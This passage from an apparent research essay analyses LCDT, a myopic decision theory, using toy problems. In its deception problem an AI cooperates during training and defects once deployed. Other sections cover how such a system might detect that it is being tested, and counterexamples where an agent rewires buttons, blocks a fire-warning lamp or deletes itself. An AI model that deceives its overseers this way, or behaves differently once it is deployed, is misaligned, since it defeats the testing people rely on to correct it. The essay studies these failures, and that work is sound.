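This is highest at d = 5/8, where it equals 25/16, or about 1.56. Always defecting is worth 1 and always cooperating 0.

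Shimi and Hubinger say that most analyses of this case reach an answer of 1/3. That answer is correct for the driver with payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, but not for their own problem, where the payoffs are 1, 4 and 0. An agent that defected with probability 1/3 in their problem would expect only 11/9, or about 1.22. Their verdict on CDT still holds at the correct probability of 5/8, since an agent that defects with that probability still gets through training 3 times in 8.

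The figure of 5/8 comes from the best plan an agent could make in advance. CDT is a rule for choosing an action once the agent faces a decision, so it might not give the same answer. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called a CDT equilibrium. A policy passes if the agent could not gain by departing from it just once, assuming it follows the policy at every other node.

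Suppose the agent's policy is to defect with probability d. It is certain to visit the training node, and it visits the deployment node with probability 1 − d. Added up over these possible visits, the values of the two departures are

Defect this once: 1 × 1 + (1 − d) × 4 = 5 − 4d

Cooperate this once: 1 × 4d + (1 − d) × 0 = 4d

The agent expects 4d if it cooperates in training and returns to its policy in deployment. The two values are equal when d = 5/8, so with one node of each kind, CDT agrees with the best plan.

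Always defecting fails the test. An agent with that policy would know it was in training, because it would never get past training, and it would see that it could cooperate once and then defect for a payoff of 4. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes the same reasoning for the driver who plans to take every exit. Under CDT, he should drive past the exit he is at, since it must be the first, and leave at the next.

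Whether CDT agrees with the best plan depends on how the agent estimates where it is. The calculation above weights each node by how often the agent expects to visit it, which at d = 5/8 gives a probability of 8/11 that the agent is in training. Cooper and colleagues call this method generalised thirding, and they credit Piccione and Rubinstein with proving that, in problems of this kind, an agent using CDT with this method can always accept the plan that is best in advance. If the agent instead divided the probability of each complete run equally among the nodes in that run, it would settle on a d of about 0.54.

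The apparent conflict between plan and action also turns up here. An agent that thinks it is in training with probability 8/11 might reconsider its whole policy and maximise

(8/11)(5d − 4d²) + (3/11)(4d)

which is highest at d = 13/16. It would then seem to regret its plan of 5/8 the moment it began to carry it out. But this formula treats the agent as choosing for both nodes at once, when it controls only what it does at the present one. If it holds its behaviour at the other node fixed at 5/8, defecting and cooperating come out equal, and it has no reason to change.

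### More nodes

For any numbers of nodes, let c = 1 − d be the probability of cooperating at each. The agent gets through training with probability cᴺ and then defects somewhere in deployment with probability 1 − cᴹ, so its expected utility is

(1 − cᴺ) × 1 + cᴺ(1 − cᴹ) × 4 = 1 + 3cᴺ − 4cᴺ⁺ᴹ

The best plan satisfies cᴹ = 3N / (4(N + M)).

Shimi and Hubinger saw no reason for CDT's probability of defecting to approach 1 except when deployment nodes far outnumber training nodes. But the formula gives a lower probability as deployment nodes are added. With one training node, the best probability of defecting is 0.625 for one deployment node, about 0.24 for ten and about 0.05 for a hundred. With a hundred deployment nodes, an agent that rarely defects at any one node gets through training about 95% of the time and is then almost certain to defect at least once. An AI system that developers test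 briefly and then use for years is closer to this case than to one with equal numbers of training and deployment nodes.

Adding a second training node complicates the case against CDT, because always defecting then passes the equilibrium test. If the agent cooperated at one training node, it would only reach the other, where its policy is to defect, and it would still get 1. An agent that already expects to defect everywhere therefore has no reason to stop. Defecting half the time would be better, worth 1.25 with two training nodes and one deployment node, but the agent would have to change its behaviour at more than one node to benefit. So CDT does not always lead to deception in this problem, though it never rules it out.

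### Why LCDT defects

Under LCDT, the agent cuts the link from its action to the overseer. Return to the case with one node of each kind, and let t be the probability that the agent is in training. If it is, the overseer's response and everything after it have some value V, which is the same for both actions. If it is in deployment, defecting gets 4 and cooperating gets 0. So

EU_L(defect) = tV + (1 − t) × 4

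EU_L(cooperate) = tV

Defecting is worth 4(1 − t) more than cooperating, so the agent defects as long as it gives any probability to being in deployment. With a prior of one half, for example, t is 2/3 and V is 1.5, so defecting is worth about 2.33 and cooperating 1.

The agent actually gets a utility of 1, because it defects at the training node and the run stops. The best plan would have given it about 1.56, or about 3.83 with a hundred deployment nodes. The developers are happy for the agent to miss out on this extra utility, because it could have got it only by deceiving them.

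The argument requires the agent to be uncertain whether it is in training. If it can tell that it is, then t = 1, and defecting and cooperating are worth the same. If cooperating takes slightly less effort, the agent cooperates in training and defects in deployment. This leaves its developers no better off than if it had planned to deceive them, even though it had no such plan.

In the comments, a defender of LCDT said it was meant to make an agent defect in deployment if and only if it defects in training. In this problem the guarantee holds because the agent's memory and senses are too poor to distinguish training from deployment. Tewolde and colleagues observe that safety tests in simulated environments also rely on the system being unable to tell that it is in a test, and that the system must forget whether it has been in a simulation before. They mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015,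 in which software in some diesel cars detected that the car was undergoing an emissions test. LCDT would have removed only one reason for building such software to behave differently during the test, and would not have made the cars pollute as much in the test as on the road.

An agent with a perfectly accurate prior raises a smaller difficulty. If it knows that it always defects, it also knows that it never reaches deployment, so again t = 1 and it is indifferent between its options. Always defecting is still the only policy consistent with its own predictions, because any doubt that it always defects makes defecting strictly better.

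The results of all the tests are as follows.

| Problem | Wanted answer | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The human's more probable action | Chooses it | Chooses it |
| Imitation with self-modification | No modification, then the same action | As wanted | As wanted, though it is indifferent to modification |
| Iterated imitation | Match the human in every early round | Fails every early round on purpose | Matches in every early round |
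| Approval computed directly | The wanted action | Chooses it | Chooses it |
| Approval given by a human | The wanted action | Chooses it | Indifferent |
| Approval with self-modification | No modification, then the wanted action | As wanted | No modification, but indifferent afterwards if a human approves |
| Imitation of HCH | HCH's more probable answer | Gives it | Gives it |
| Imitation of HCH with self-modification | No modification, then the same answer | Changes its model of HCH | As wanted, though it is indifferent to modification |
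| (N,M)-deception | Always defect | Defects with probability 5/8 when N = M = 1 | Always defects if unsure where it is |

### Four variants

Shimi and Hubinger planned to propose a range of myopic decision theories but rejected all except LCDT. The alternatives cut fewer links than LCDT, cut more, or fill the gaps left by cut links with something more pessimistic than an average.

LCDT[N] lets the agent's influence pass through N other decision nodes before it cuts the link. (This N is unrelated to the number of training nodes.) LCDT[0] is LCDT itself, and as N grows without limit the theory turns into CDT. Even one step is too many if the aim is to let the agent ask for a door to be opened without letting it plan an elaborate deception. In iterated imitation, an LCDT[1] agent expects its early mistakes to influence the human's last choice, so it fails on purpose. In the deception problem,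 it expects the overseer to respond to what it does, so it no longer always defects. It also changes its model of HCH, since the simulated humans are only one step away. Shimi and Hubinger say that it modifies itself in the approval problems too, but they do not explain why. It is hard to see what the agent would gain, since a formula computes the approval and the agent's existing algorithm already chooses well.

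Symmetric CDT cuts the links between all decision nodes, including those between two other agents. An agent using it is in effect an LCDT agent that expects everyone else to use LCDT too. It does not deceive, but it also can't understand a conversation between other people. In its model of HCH, the woman who asks her copies about the steel and the traffic on a bridge gives the same verdict whatever they tell her. An agent that imitates HCH using this model will get many answers wrong. LCDT avoids this because it cuts only links on paths that begin at the agent's own action, and the exchanges inside HCH are not on any such path.

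Nash LCDT makes the same cuts as LCDT, but instead of averaging over the prior, the agent assumes that everyone downstream of its action will do whatever leaves it worst off. In the version of the HCH problem where the agent can modify its model, the worst the simulated humans can do to an imitator is choose between two answers at random, since any preference for one would give it a better than even chance of matching. The agent then values both answers at 0.5 and cannot decide. An agent that depends on a human's approval is stuck in the same way, because it assumes she will refuse to approve anything.

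Nash CDT combines this pessimism with uncut links, so the agent expects others to see what it has done and then respond as harmfully as they can. In the door example from the start, it would assume that the person keeps the door shut whether or not it asks. In a matching game, it would expect a downstream opponent to see its answer and give a different one. Shimi and Hubinger thought Nash CDT had Nash LCDT's faults in a worse form and doubted that agents this suspicious would get much done.

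## How a causal model tells agents from other things

An LCDT agent cuts links only at nodes labeled as agents, and Shimi and Hubinger admit in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that none of the theory's guarantees hold without these labels. They supplied the labels themselves in their test problems. When a system learns its own causal model, its designers need another way to mark which variables represent agents' choices.

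### A person modelled as nerve cells

Suppose the accurate model in the door example replaces the node for the person's choice with a chain of nodes for her ear, several groups of brain cells and the muscles of her arm. Each node responds to the previous one by a fixed rule, and the chain gives the same probabilities as before that she opens the door after silence, a request or the lie about a parcel.

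No node in the chain is an agent, so the LCDT agent cuts no links. It therefore plans with its accurate model and lies, as a CDT agent would. That model contains no error to correct, and it may well predict her better than a model with a single node for her choice.

A commenter on the post described two plans of this type. An agent that could never plan to influence a person might still look for inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that produce the results it wants. An agent that could never plan to influence its later self might change a few logic gates in its own processor. The reply was that the model should recognise when it has split an agent into parts and still treat the whole as beyond its influence, but the reply included no method for doing this.

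A model can also be too coarse. Koen Holtman's comment notes that one node in a learned model may cover much of the surroundings, such as the vases, conveyor belts and people in a room. If the node has a label, the agent ignores its own effects on the vases, and if it has none, the people are unprotected. Splitting the node could separate the people from the rest.

Holtman thought that even imperfect labels would suppress some manipulation, because they would block whatever passes through a labelled node. The agent could still use routes that avoid those nodes. If the label covers a woman's deliberate choices and not her reflexes, the agent has no reason to persuade her to press the door button, but it may have a reason to startle her so that she falls against it.

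### Predicting by goals or by mechanism

Shimi and Hubinger suggested that an LCDT agent might learn its labels by imitating how people use the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) explains that, on this view, there is roughly no truth independent of the observer about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. One can only ask how well treating it as one predicts its behavior.

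*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the idea into a calculation. It borrows three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws predict its path more easily. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of numbers, but it is easily described as wanting to win at Go.

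Their method compares two families of descriptions. A device description maps what a system receives directly to what it does. An agent description gives the system a goal and assumes that it usually picks the best action for that goal. With equal prior odds,

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed actions, weighted by how plausible each description was beforehand, and D is the same average for the device descriptions.

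Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend on its last move and on which of six kinds of cell lay ahead, which allows about 280 trillion (4²⁴) fixed rules. An agent's goal was one of the balloons, and it made mistakes at an unknown rate. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better description.

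| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

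When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. When the observer considered only agents with one unchanging goal, the device descriptions scored 64.49 and the agent descriptions 92.14, where lower is better. When the observer also allowed agents that switch goals, the agent descriptions scored 30.30 for the same path, which was better than the device descriptions.

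The method would easily label the person at the door as an agent if an observer applied it to her whole body over a day. But Orseau and colleagues assume that somebody has already picked out a system with definite inputs and outputs. If the observer picked one of her nerve cells instead, the method would probably classify it as a device that fires when its inputs are strong enough. The same is true of her other nerve cells, so in a model made of individual cells, nothing would be labelled as an agent.

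Whether something is classed as an agent also depends on how efficiently the observer can use each kind of description. If a device can be any computer program, one possible device is a program that chooses a goal and pursues it. The length of that program limits how far the agent descriptions can outperform the device descriptions. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting running time as well, which weakens the effect. This dependence on the observer is awkward for LCDT, because the better a system gets at predicting people mechanically, the less reason there is to label them as agents, and those labels are supposed to restrain the system.

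### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make two objections to this method in *Discovering Agents*. First, a goal cannot shorten the description of someone who only opens a door or leaves it shut, because they have too few possible behaviours. Second, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly like something that wants to stop the water. The paper instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

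The method pairs every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes, written P(variable | its causes). The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. A diagram that includes the mechanism variables is called a mechanised causal graph, and it can show one mechanism responding to another.

1. Take two variables, mechanisms included, and hold all the others fixed. Change one of the two. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it. Do this for every pair.
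2. Take an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V. Disconnect W from everything it affects. If V's mechanism still responds, V may be responding to W for its own sake.
3. Now disconnect V, instead of W, from everything it affects. If V's mechanism stops responding, it was responding because of what V could bring about.
4. An arrow that passes both tests is a terminal arrow. Label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

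For example, a causal model of a thermostat might have four variables: its reading, the heater switch, the temperature an hour later and the occupants' comfort. If someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still turn the machine on when the room was cold. It would also keep the same rule if the occupants came to prefer a cold room. No mechanism responds to another, so the procedure finds no decision.

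The result changes if the diagram includes the thermostat's designers and they know about the replacement. The designers would reverse the rule, so an arrow runs from the temperature's mechanism to the switch's. They would also reverse it if the occupants preferred the cold, so a second arrow runs from comfort's mechanism to the switch's.

The arrow from comfort passes both tests. Comfort affects nothing else in the diagram, so disconnecting it makes no difference, and if the switch no longer controlled the machine, the designers would have no reason to change the rule. The arrow from temperature fails the test in step 2 because if comfort no longer depended on temperature, the designers would not care whether the machine heated or cooled. The switch is therefore a decision, comfort is its utility, and temperature is only a means to comfort.

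Kenton and colleagues accept that a thermostat alone is not an agent, but that a thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies stay fixed after training. LCDT would therefore not stop an agent from manipulating such a system unless the agent's diagram included the system's training.

The procedure has one property that suits LCDT. It finds every decision, though it may wrongly label some other variables too, as long as:

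- the diagram contains the decision's utility, or something on the way to it;
- that variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour;
- an experimenter can make a change that alters the agent's best policy;
- the agent can respond to the change.

Removing the false labels requires stronger assumptions, including that every agent always maximises its expected utility. One of these assumptions fails in a game where a human and a robot share the same utility, so the procedure treats them as one agent. This doesn't matter for LCDT, because an LCDT agent cuts the links to decision nodes regardless of which agent they belong to.

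Failing to identify a decision does more damage. Kenton and colleagues give a case in which one player's action affects only the other player's utility. One example might be a woman who punishes cheats at some trouble to herself, gaining nothing from any particular punishment, because her reputation for it keeps people honest. If the experimenter holds everyone else's rules fixed, the woman no longer has any reason to adapt hers, so the procedure classifies her choice as a chance event.

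The definition correctly labels the person at the door as an agent if the diagram has one node for her choice. If we put an angry dog behind the door and tell her about it, she stops opening the door when asked, because her rule responds to what opening it would lead to.

She can also be modeled with three nodes: a memory of what is behind the door, a group of cells that fires if someone asks and the memory contains no dog, and an arm that moves if the cells fire. The cells and the arm follow the same rules whether or not there is a dog. Only the memory changes, and it would change even if nothing else in her brain could use it, so its arrow fails the test in step 3. None of the three nodes gets a label, and the LCDT agent is again free to lie to her. Kenton and colleagues say that how finely one divides a system into variables may affect whether the procedure finds any agents, but they do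 not work through a case like this.

### Does agency depend on the description?

Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame, and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame. They illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and the accuracy of the thermometer's readings. When the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is the utility. If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision.

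An LCDT agent using the smaller diagram would cut any link from its own action to the thermometer, so it would plan as if it could not bend the thermometer.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that attributing agency to a system requires four arbitrary commitments, one for each property that agency requires. One is where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. Another determines whether the system is the source of its own actions.

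*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats agency as a perspective that an observer can choose to take on a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle. LCDT does not need to know what an agent wants, so competing accounts of its goals would not matter. But if there is no fact about which systems are agents, the designer of an LCDT system has to choose which ones it will treat as agents and so be unable to manipulate.

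*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects frame-dependence because that view makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system. The paper sorts systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and holds that genuine agency arises only in the highest. Being in that class is a necessary condition for agency, so the test can only rule systems out. It could still be useful to LCDT because, if the theory is right, a designer who labelled everything in the highest class as an agent would include all the agents, along with some other things.

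Other recent definitions differ on which parts of the person at the door count as agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition by Kenton and colleagues and requires, among other things, that an agent can represent how actions relate to outcomes. A single nerve cell presumably can't do this, so it wouldn't count as an agent.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, start from biology and separate several conditions that other definitions often combine. Roughly, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going, goal-directed if its activity favours its own survival, and an agent if it adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation. A living cell plausibly meets the first two conditions. If a designer gave labels to everything that is goal-directed in this sense, models of a woman and her lawn as cells would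 contain many labels. A model of the woman as molecules, or of a computer program as logic gates, would still contain none.

### Labels that reach down to the parts

An obvious repair is to extend an agent's label to all of its parts. If the woman is an agent, her nerve cells inherit her label, and an LCDT agent cuts each path where it enters her. At the door, it would cut the link from the sound of its voice to her ear and average over its prior, so it would gain nothing by lying.

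The agent's action may reach another person by several paths at once. If the agent asks her for something by speaking and beckoning, one path runs through her hearing and another through her sight. Suppose the prior gives asking a probability of one half, and the agent fills in each cut path with a separate draw from it. In half of the cases the agent considers, she either hears a request from an agent that is standing still or sees a silent agent beckoning. This is the same problem as the piano movers', but within one person. The agent can solve it by drawing a single imagined action and using it for both senses.

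It is harder to say what counts as part of her. Her brain does, but her pacemaker and her diary are less clear. If her whole body were protected, the agent would plan as if nothing it did could affect it, so a penalty for injuring her would no longer restrain the agent.

The agent also needs to know which of its fine-grained variables make up the other agent. Ordinary causal diagrams are poorly suited to showing this. Kenton and colleagues advise that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. A diagram with a node for the other agent's choice and nodes for the cells that produce it would break that rule.

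Shimi and Hubinger hoped that finite factored sets, a framework Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2021, would help, although they had not studied them in detail. The framework starts from a finite set of possible worlds, and a variable is any way of sorting the worlds into groups. Certain variables serve as factors, chosen so that picking one group from each factor always leaves exactly one world. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.

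Suppose the woman's brain has only two cells, and she opens the door if and only if both fire. The two cells are the factors, and they give four worlds. Her choice is also a variable, which separates the one world where both cells fire from the other three. Its history contains both cells, so the framework can include her choice and her cells in one model and relate them exactly. A rule against influencing her choice could then cover both cells. But the mathematics does not show which of the many ways of sorting the four worlds is her choice and needs a label.

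Protection at every level can also make training discourage labels. In the door example, a system that models the woman as unlabelled cells lies and almost always gets the door open, while one that labels her keeps silent and usually finds it shut. Training that rewards an open door therefore favours descriptions of the world that contain no agents. Rewarding accurate prediction as well would not remove this pressure, because a model of her cells can be perfectly accurate.

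The pressure disappears when the system gains nothing by influencing people, such as when it imitates a human whose choice it cannot affect. It returns when the system can alter its own model of HCH, because an imitator that does not label the simulated humans gains by rewriting them.

### Labelling too much

A commenter suspected that LCDT would stop working once a system became intelligent enough, because some concept of agents is so natural to learn. The reply was that learning this concept helps LCDT, which needs a model that either labels agents correctly or labels too many things as agents. Shimi and Hubinger expect large language models especially to have the concept, because they must reproduce many texts that rely on it.

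They are probably right that a capable system would learn the concept. But the commenter's examples of nerve cells and logic gates could also arise in a system that has learned it, because the system might know that the woman is an agent and still plan with a model of her cells. The designers have to ensure that the system uses the concept to label the model it plans with.

Shimi and Hubinger's other reason for optimism is that people tend to see agents where there are none, so a system that copied their habits would tend to label too many things as agents rather than too few. If every real agent has a label, the extra labels don't give an LCDT agent any reason to deceive a real one, but they do make it less useful. An LCDT agent that labels a thermostat as an agent has no reason to turn the dial, and a robot that labels the scale weighing its apples has no reason to pick any.

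Labelling too many things as agents is safe only if no real agent is left unlabelled. Suppose an LCDT agent wants a warm room and labels the thermostat but not the woman beside it. It can no longer plan to use the dial, so tricking her into lighting a fire may become its best option. An extra label can also make the agent overlook a danger. If it is driving a car and labels the automatic brake, it plans as if its driving had no effect on whether the brake comes on.

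## Wrong predictions after the links are cut

Even when every agent is labeled correctly, an LCDT agent can plan with an inconsistent model. It predicts the physical effects of its action correctly, but it expects other agents to behave as they would on average under its prior over its own action, and these two predictions can contradict each other.

### The kite

In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Joe Collman gave an example in which a man is flying a kite. The agent can either remark on the lovely weather or burn the kite. The man can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily.

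Collman supposes that the prior gives burning a probability of 0.1. For simplicity, we assume the man steers the kite if he has one and gesticulates if he doesn't. The agent cuts the arrow from the kite to the man's choice and uses its prior for that choice instead, so it expects him to steer with probability 0.9 whatever it does. It keeps the arrow from its action to the kite because there is no agent between them. When the agent considers burning the kite, its planning model therefore predicts that the kite will be ash and that the man will still steer it with probability 0.9.

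Another commenter had already asked how an agent could treat a person's decision as independent of its action when the action changes what the person is able to do. Shimi answered that the agent averages over the person's possible options in the same way. His intuition was that the person already has some expectation of what the agent will do, and the agent can't change it. That works for a man's expectation that the agent will leave his kite alone, since he may go on expecting it. But if the agent burns the kite, he can't fly it, whatever he expected.

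### Choices and options

An action can influence which option someone picks, and it can influence which options she has. Write S for the set of options open to her and h for her choice. Then

P(h | do(a)) = Σ P(S | do(a)) × P(h | S, do(a))

where the sum runs over the possible sets S. LCDT replaces the whole of the left-hand side with an average over imagined actions, so it removes the agent's influence on both factors.

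Collman did not object to removing the influence on the second factor. If the agent insults the man and predicts that he will keep steering the kite as before, it assumes something strange about how he thinks, but such a man could exist. But nobody can steer a kite that no longer exists, so ignoring the influence on the first factor makes the agent's picture of the world contradictory.

A designer might keep the agent's influence on the first factor and average only the second. The agent would then correctly predict that a man without a kite will gesticulate. But it could also control people by taking away their options. If it wanted a woman to leave by the east door, it would gain nothing by telling her the west door was stuck, but it could lock it.

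Collman thought the difficulty went far beyond kites, because almost any action with consequences changes what somebody can do later, if only slightly. An agent that uses a litre of water leaves a litre less for everyone else. He concluded that an LCDT agent faces a dilemma:

- It can believe that its actions do nothing at all. It then has no reason to prefer any action to another.
- It can use a model that asserts incompatible things. It might be 99% certain that the kite is gone and 80% certain that the man is still flying it.

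As Shimi and Hubinger define the theory, the agent does the second, because it deletes only the arrows that lead into other agents' decisions.

### Does the contradiction matter?

Shimi denied that there was a contradiction, because the diagram is consistent in itself once the agent has cut the link and given the man's choice its new probabilities. Collman asked him for a case in which an LCDT agent changes someone's options and still draws coherent conclusions about the result. Shimi said there was no such case, and that the theory did not need one. An agent can imitate HCH without altering anyone's options, and he was glad that it would have no incentive to alter them. Collman replied that it would alter them anyway. (Even a computer that only answers questions uses electricity and heats the room.)

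Hubinger accepted that the model was odd and asked what harm it would do. The agent could still imitate HCH without deceiving anyone, and it could still learn, because the contradiction arises only when it makes a decision.

Koen Holtman pictured the man miming the gestures that would move the kite left, perhaps even holding a string with nothing attached to the other end. Holtman thought this was weird but wouldn't call it a contradiction, because a causal model returns a score for any action the agent considers. That score may be meaningless, though, which can lead to a useless or dangerous decision. He also thought a designer might deliberately put a falsehood into the model if it removed a dangerous incentive and left the agent fairly good at its job.

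Collman agreed that the model was coherent in its own terms. By "incoherent" he meant that it had no clear translation into probabilities for real worlds, because different parts of it use different probabilities that the kite exists. He too worried about meaningless scores.

Some invented payoffs show how such a score can arise. The agent gains 10 if the man flies his kite and 0.5 from the warmth of a fire. In one diagram, the agent gets the 10 whenever the man makes steering movements, while in another the kite must also exist.

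| Theory and diagram | Value of the remark | Value of burning the kite |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, either diagram | 10 | 0.5 |
| LCDT, 10 for steering movements | 9 | 9.5 |
| LCDT, 10 for steering movements with a kite | 9 | 0.5 |

The LCDT agent burns the kite with the first diagram and makes its remark with the second. CDT gives the same values with both, because the man never steers without a kite in the accurate model, so the diagrams differ only in cases that never occur.

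The two diagrams therefore describe the world equally well, and an agent that learned its model from experience could have ended up with either. It has never seen anyone steer a kite that isn't there, so its experience does not determine how valuable that would be. Holtman mentioned a related worry, that an altered model may feed its learned functions inputs far outside their training range. Such a function could return almost any number for the miming man.

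### Self-deletion and how the diagram is drawn

Collman made the same point about the agent that deletes itself to free disk space. Suppose the later self's answers are worth 5 and the freed space is worth 0.01. Deletion is then actually worth 0.01, and staying is worth 5. But if an LCDT agent's prior probability of deletion is r, it values the later self's answers at 5(1 − r) whether it deletes itself or not.

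In one diagram, an arrow runs directly from deletion to the amount of free space. The agent keeps that arrow, so it values deletion at 0.01 more than staying, whatever r is, and deletes itself. In the other diagram, deletion changes how much space the later self takes up, which determines how much is free. If the later self's size counts as part of the later self, the agent cuts the link from deletion to that size. Deletion then appears to free no space, so the agent has no reason to delete itself.

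Collman suggested fixing this by making the second kind of diagram the rule, so that a modeller who can draw an effect as passing either through another agent or around it draws it through the agent.

This is awkward if the other agent acts long after the effect. If the man will not fly his kite for another two months, an arrow can't run backwards from his flying to today's ashes. Collman would therefore place a new node immediately after the agent's action. This node holds a prediction of which options the man will have, and it counts as part of the man when the agent decides. The modeller then uses the prediction to deduce everything that happens between the agent's action and the man's.

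With the prior of 0.1, the new node gives a probability of 0.9 that the man has a kite, whatever the agent does. The agent therefore wrongly concludes that setting fire to the kite would not affect whether it survives. However, the kite and the man's steering are now consistent with each other.

The modeller also has to treat the warmth of the fire this way. If the warmth keeps its own arrow, burning is worth 9.5 and the remark 9, so the agent burns the kite, expecting the fire to warm it but probably leave the kite unharmed. If the modeller deduces the warmth from the man's options too, both actions are worth 9 + 0.05 = 9.05 and the agent is indifferent. The smoke and ash would also have to pass through the new node. Since almost every action changes somebody's options a little, a thorough modeller produces an agent that believes it can do nothing, which was the first half of Collman's dilemma.

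Collman worried about this and was not sure the repair worked. A coarser description of people's options might make it more practical. If the node records whether the man can fly a kite but ignores small changes to his surroundings, most actions don't change the node and the agent can still act, though the smaller contradictions come back.

He also doubted that the repair would prevent harmful side effects, because an agent that thinks it can't burn a kite has no reason to be careful with matches near one.

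### Rewired buttons

LCDT stops an agent from planning to change someone's choice, but the agent can still plan to change the effects of that choice. A commenter gave the example of a person deciding between two buttons. The agent swaps the wires, so each button does what the other used to do. In the agent's planning model, the swap doesn't affect which button she presses, but it does change what happens when she presses it.

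In a version with invented numbers, button A turns the heating off and button B turns it on. A woman wants it off with probability 0.9. The agent gains 10 if the heating is on and loses 1 if it swaps the wires. She checks the wires before she presses a button, so she will notice the swap unless the agent hides it and loses another 1. Under the prior, the agent leaves the wires alone with probability 1.

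| Action | Value under CDT | Value under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wires alone | 1 | 1 |
| Swap them openly | 0 | 8 |
| Swap them and hide it | 7 | 7 |

A CDT agent swaps the wires and hides the swap, because it knows that she would otherwise see it and press the other button. An LCDT agent swaps them openly, because in its model she presses A with probability 0.9 even if the changed wires are in plain view. She notices, presses B and gets the heating she wanted, so the LCDT agent loses 1 and gains nothing.

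The reply to the commenter was that this is open misbehaviour rather than deception, since the agent would reveal the swap to anyone watching. The commenter's more cautious view was that the agent would make no effort to hide the swap but would have no incentive to reveal it either. If the person choosing doesn't usually check the wires, an LCDT agent can thwart her choice as effectively as a deceptive agent.

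Forbidding the agent to influence anything downstream of another agent would block the swap, but it would also stop the agent from imitating anyone. Whether the agent's answer matches a human's depends on both answers, so the match is downstream of the human. Hubinger pointed out in the same comment thread that an LCDT agent is willing to influence such variables, but not through the other agent.

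### Harm for a small gain

An LCDT agent may also do great harm unintentionally. Collman observed that it will accept an arbitrarily bad outcome through other agents for a tiny gain on a causal path that doesn't involve them.

Suppose a delivery robot is looking for somewhere to stop. A fire has started, and a watchman will report it if he sees a warning lamp. The robot can stop in front of the lamp or a metre further on, which takes 0.01 more energy. Its utility function subtracts 1,000 if nobody reports the fire.

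A CDT robot drives the extra metre. An LCDT robot cuts the link from the lamp to the watchman's decision. If its prior probability of blocking the lamp is r, it expects to lose 1,000r through an unreported fire wherever it stops. Blocking the lamp saves 0.01, so the robot blocks it.

The robot's designers gave it a goal they would probably endorse. It doesn't want the building to burn down, and it would use an extinguisher if it had one, because the extinguisher's effect on the fire wouldn't depend on another agent. Collman expected an LCDT agent to behave unacceptably with almost any goal, in almost any setting where its actions could harm agents we care about.

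Hubinger's answer was to give the agent the goal of imitating HCH. Without going through another agent, it can then influence only one part of its utility, which is how closely its next action matches HCH's. HCH wouldn't delete itself to free disk space, so a good imitator wouldn't either. This answer gives up on using LCDT to pursue most other goals directly.

### Would the faults show in training?

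Hubinger also replied more generally that such faults, including self-deletion, would show up in training. Developers could then adjust an LCDT agent until it behaved well and trust it not to behave differently in deployment.

This would make tests much more informative. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that their system has a goal that would make it misbehave, and it passes 30 tests. If the system is one that would deceive them, it would have passed with either goal, so the chance of a bad goal is still 50%. An LCDT system with a bad goal does not suppress its misbehavior to pass tests. If it misbehaves in each test with probability 0.1, it passes all 30 only about 4% of the time. After 30 passes, the chance that the system has a bad goal is then also about 4%.

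But those 30 tests have to include situations in which the fault can appear. Tests in a simulated building without warning lamps can't show that the robot will block one. Even realistic training can miss rare events. If the right combination of fire, lamp and parking space comes up on one day in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that it never comes up in 10,000 days of training. Once deployed, a fleet of 10,000 robots would meet it about once a day. The fault can therefore appear only in deployment even though LCDT has removed the reason to deceive and no robot was waiting for its release to misbehave.

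The developers must also notice the fault. The commenter who proposed the rewired buttons pointed out that if the developers correct every rewiring they notice, only the ones they miss will remain. Training then selects for hidden interference, even though the agent never tried to hide anything.

Faults can also be difficult to correct. Raising the robot's penalty for an unreported fire from 1,000 to 1,000,000 has no effect, because the expected penalty is still the same wherever the robot stops, and blocking the lamp still saves 0.01. The developers would need a penalty that does not depend on what a person does, such as one that software applies whenever something covers the lamp. They would need others for fire exits, road signs and anything else that people have to see or use.

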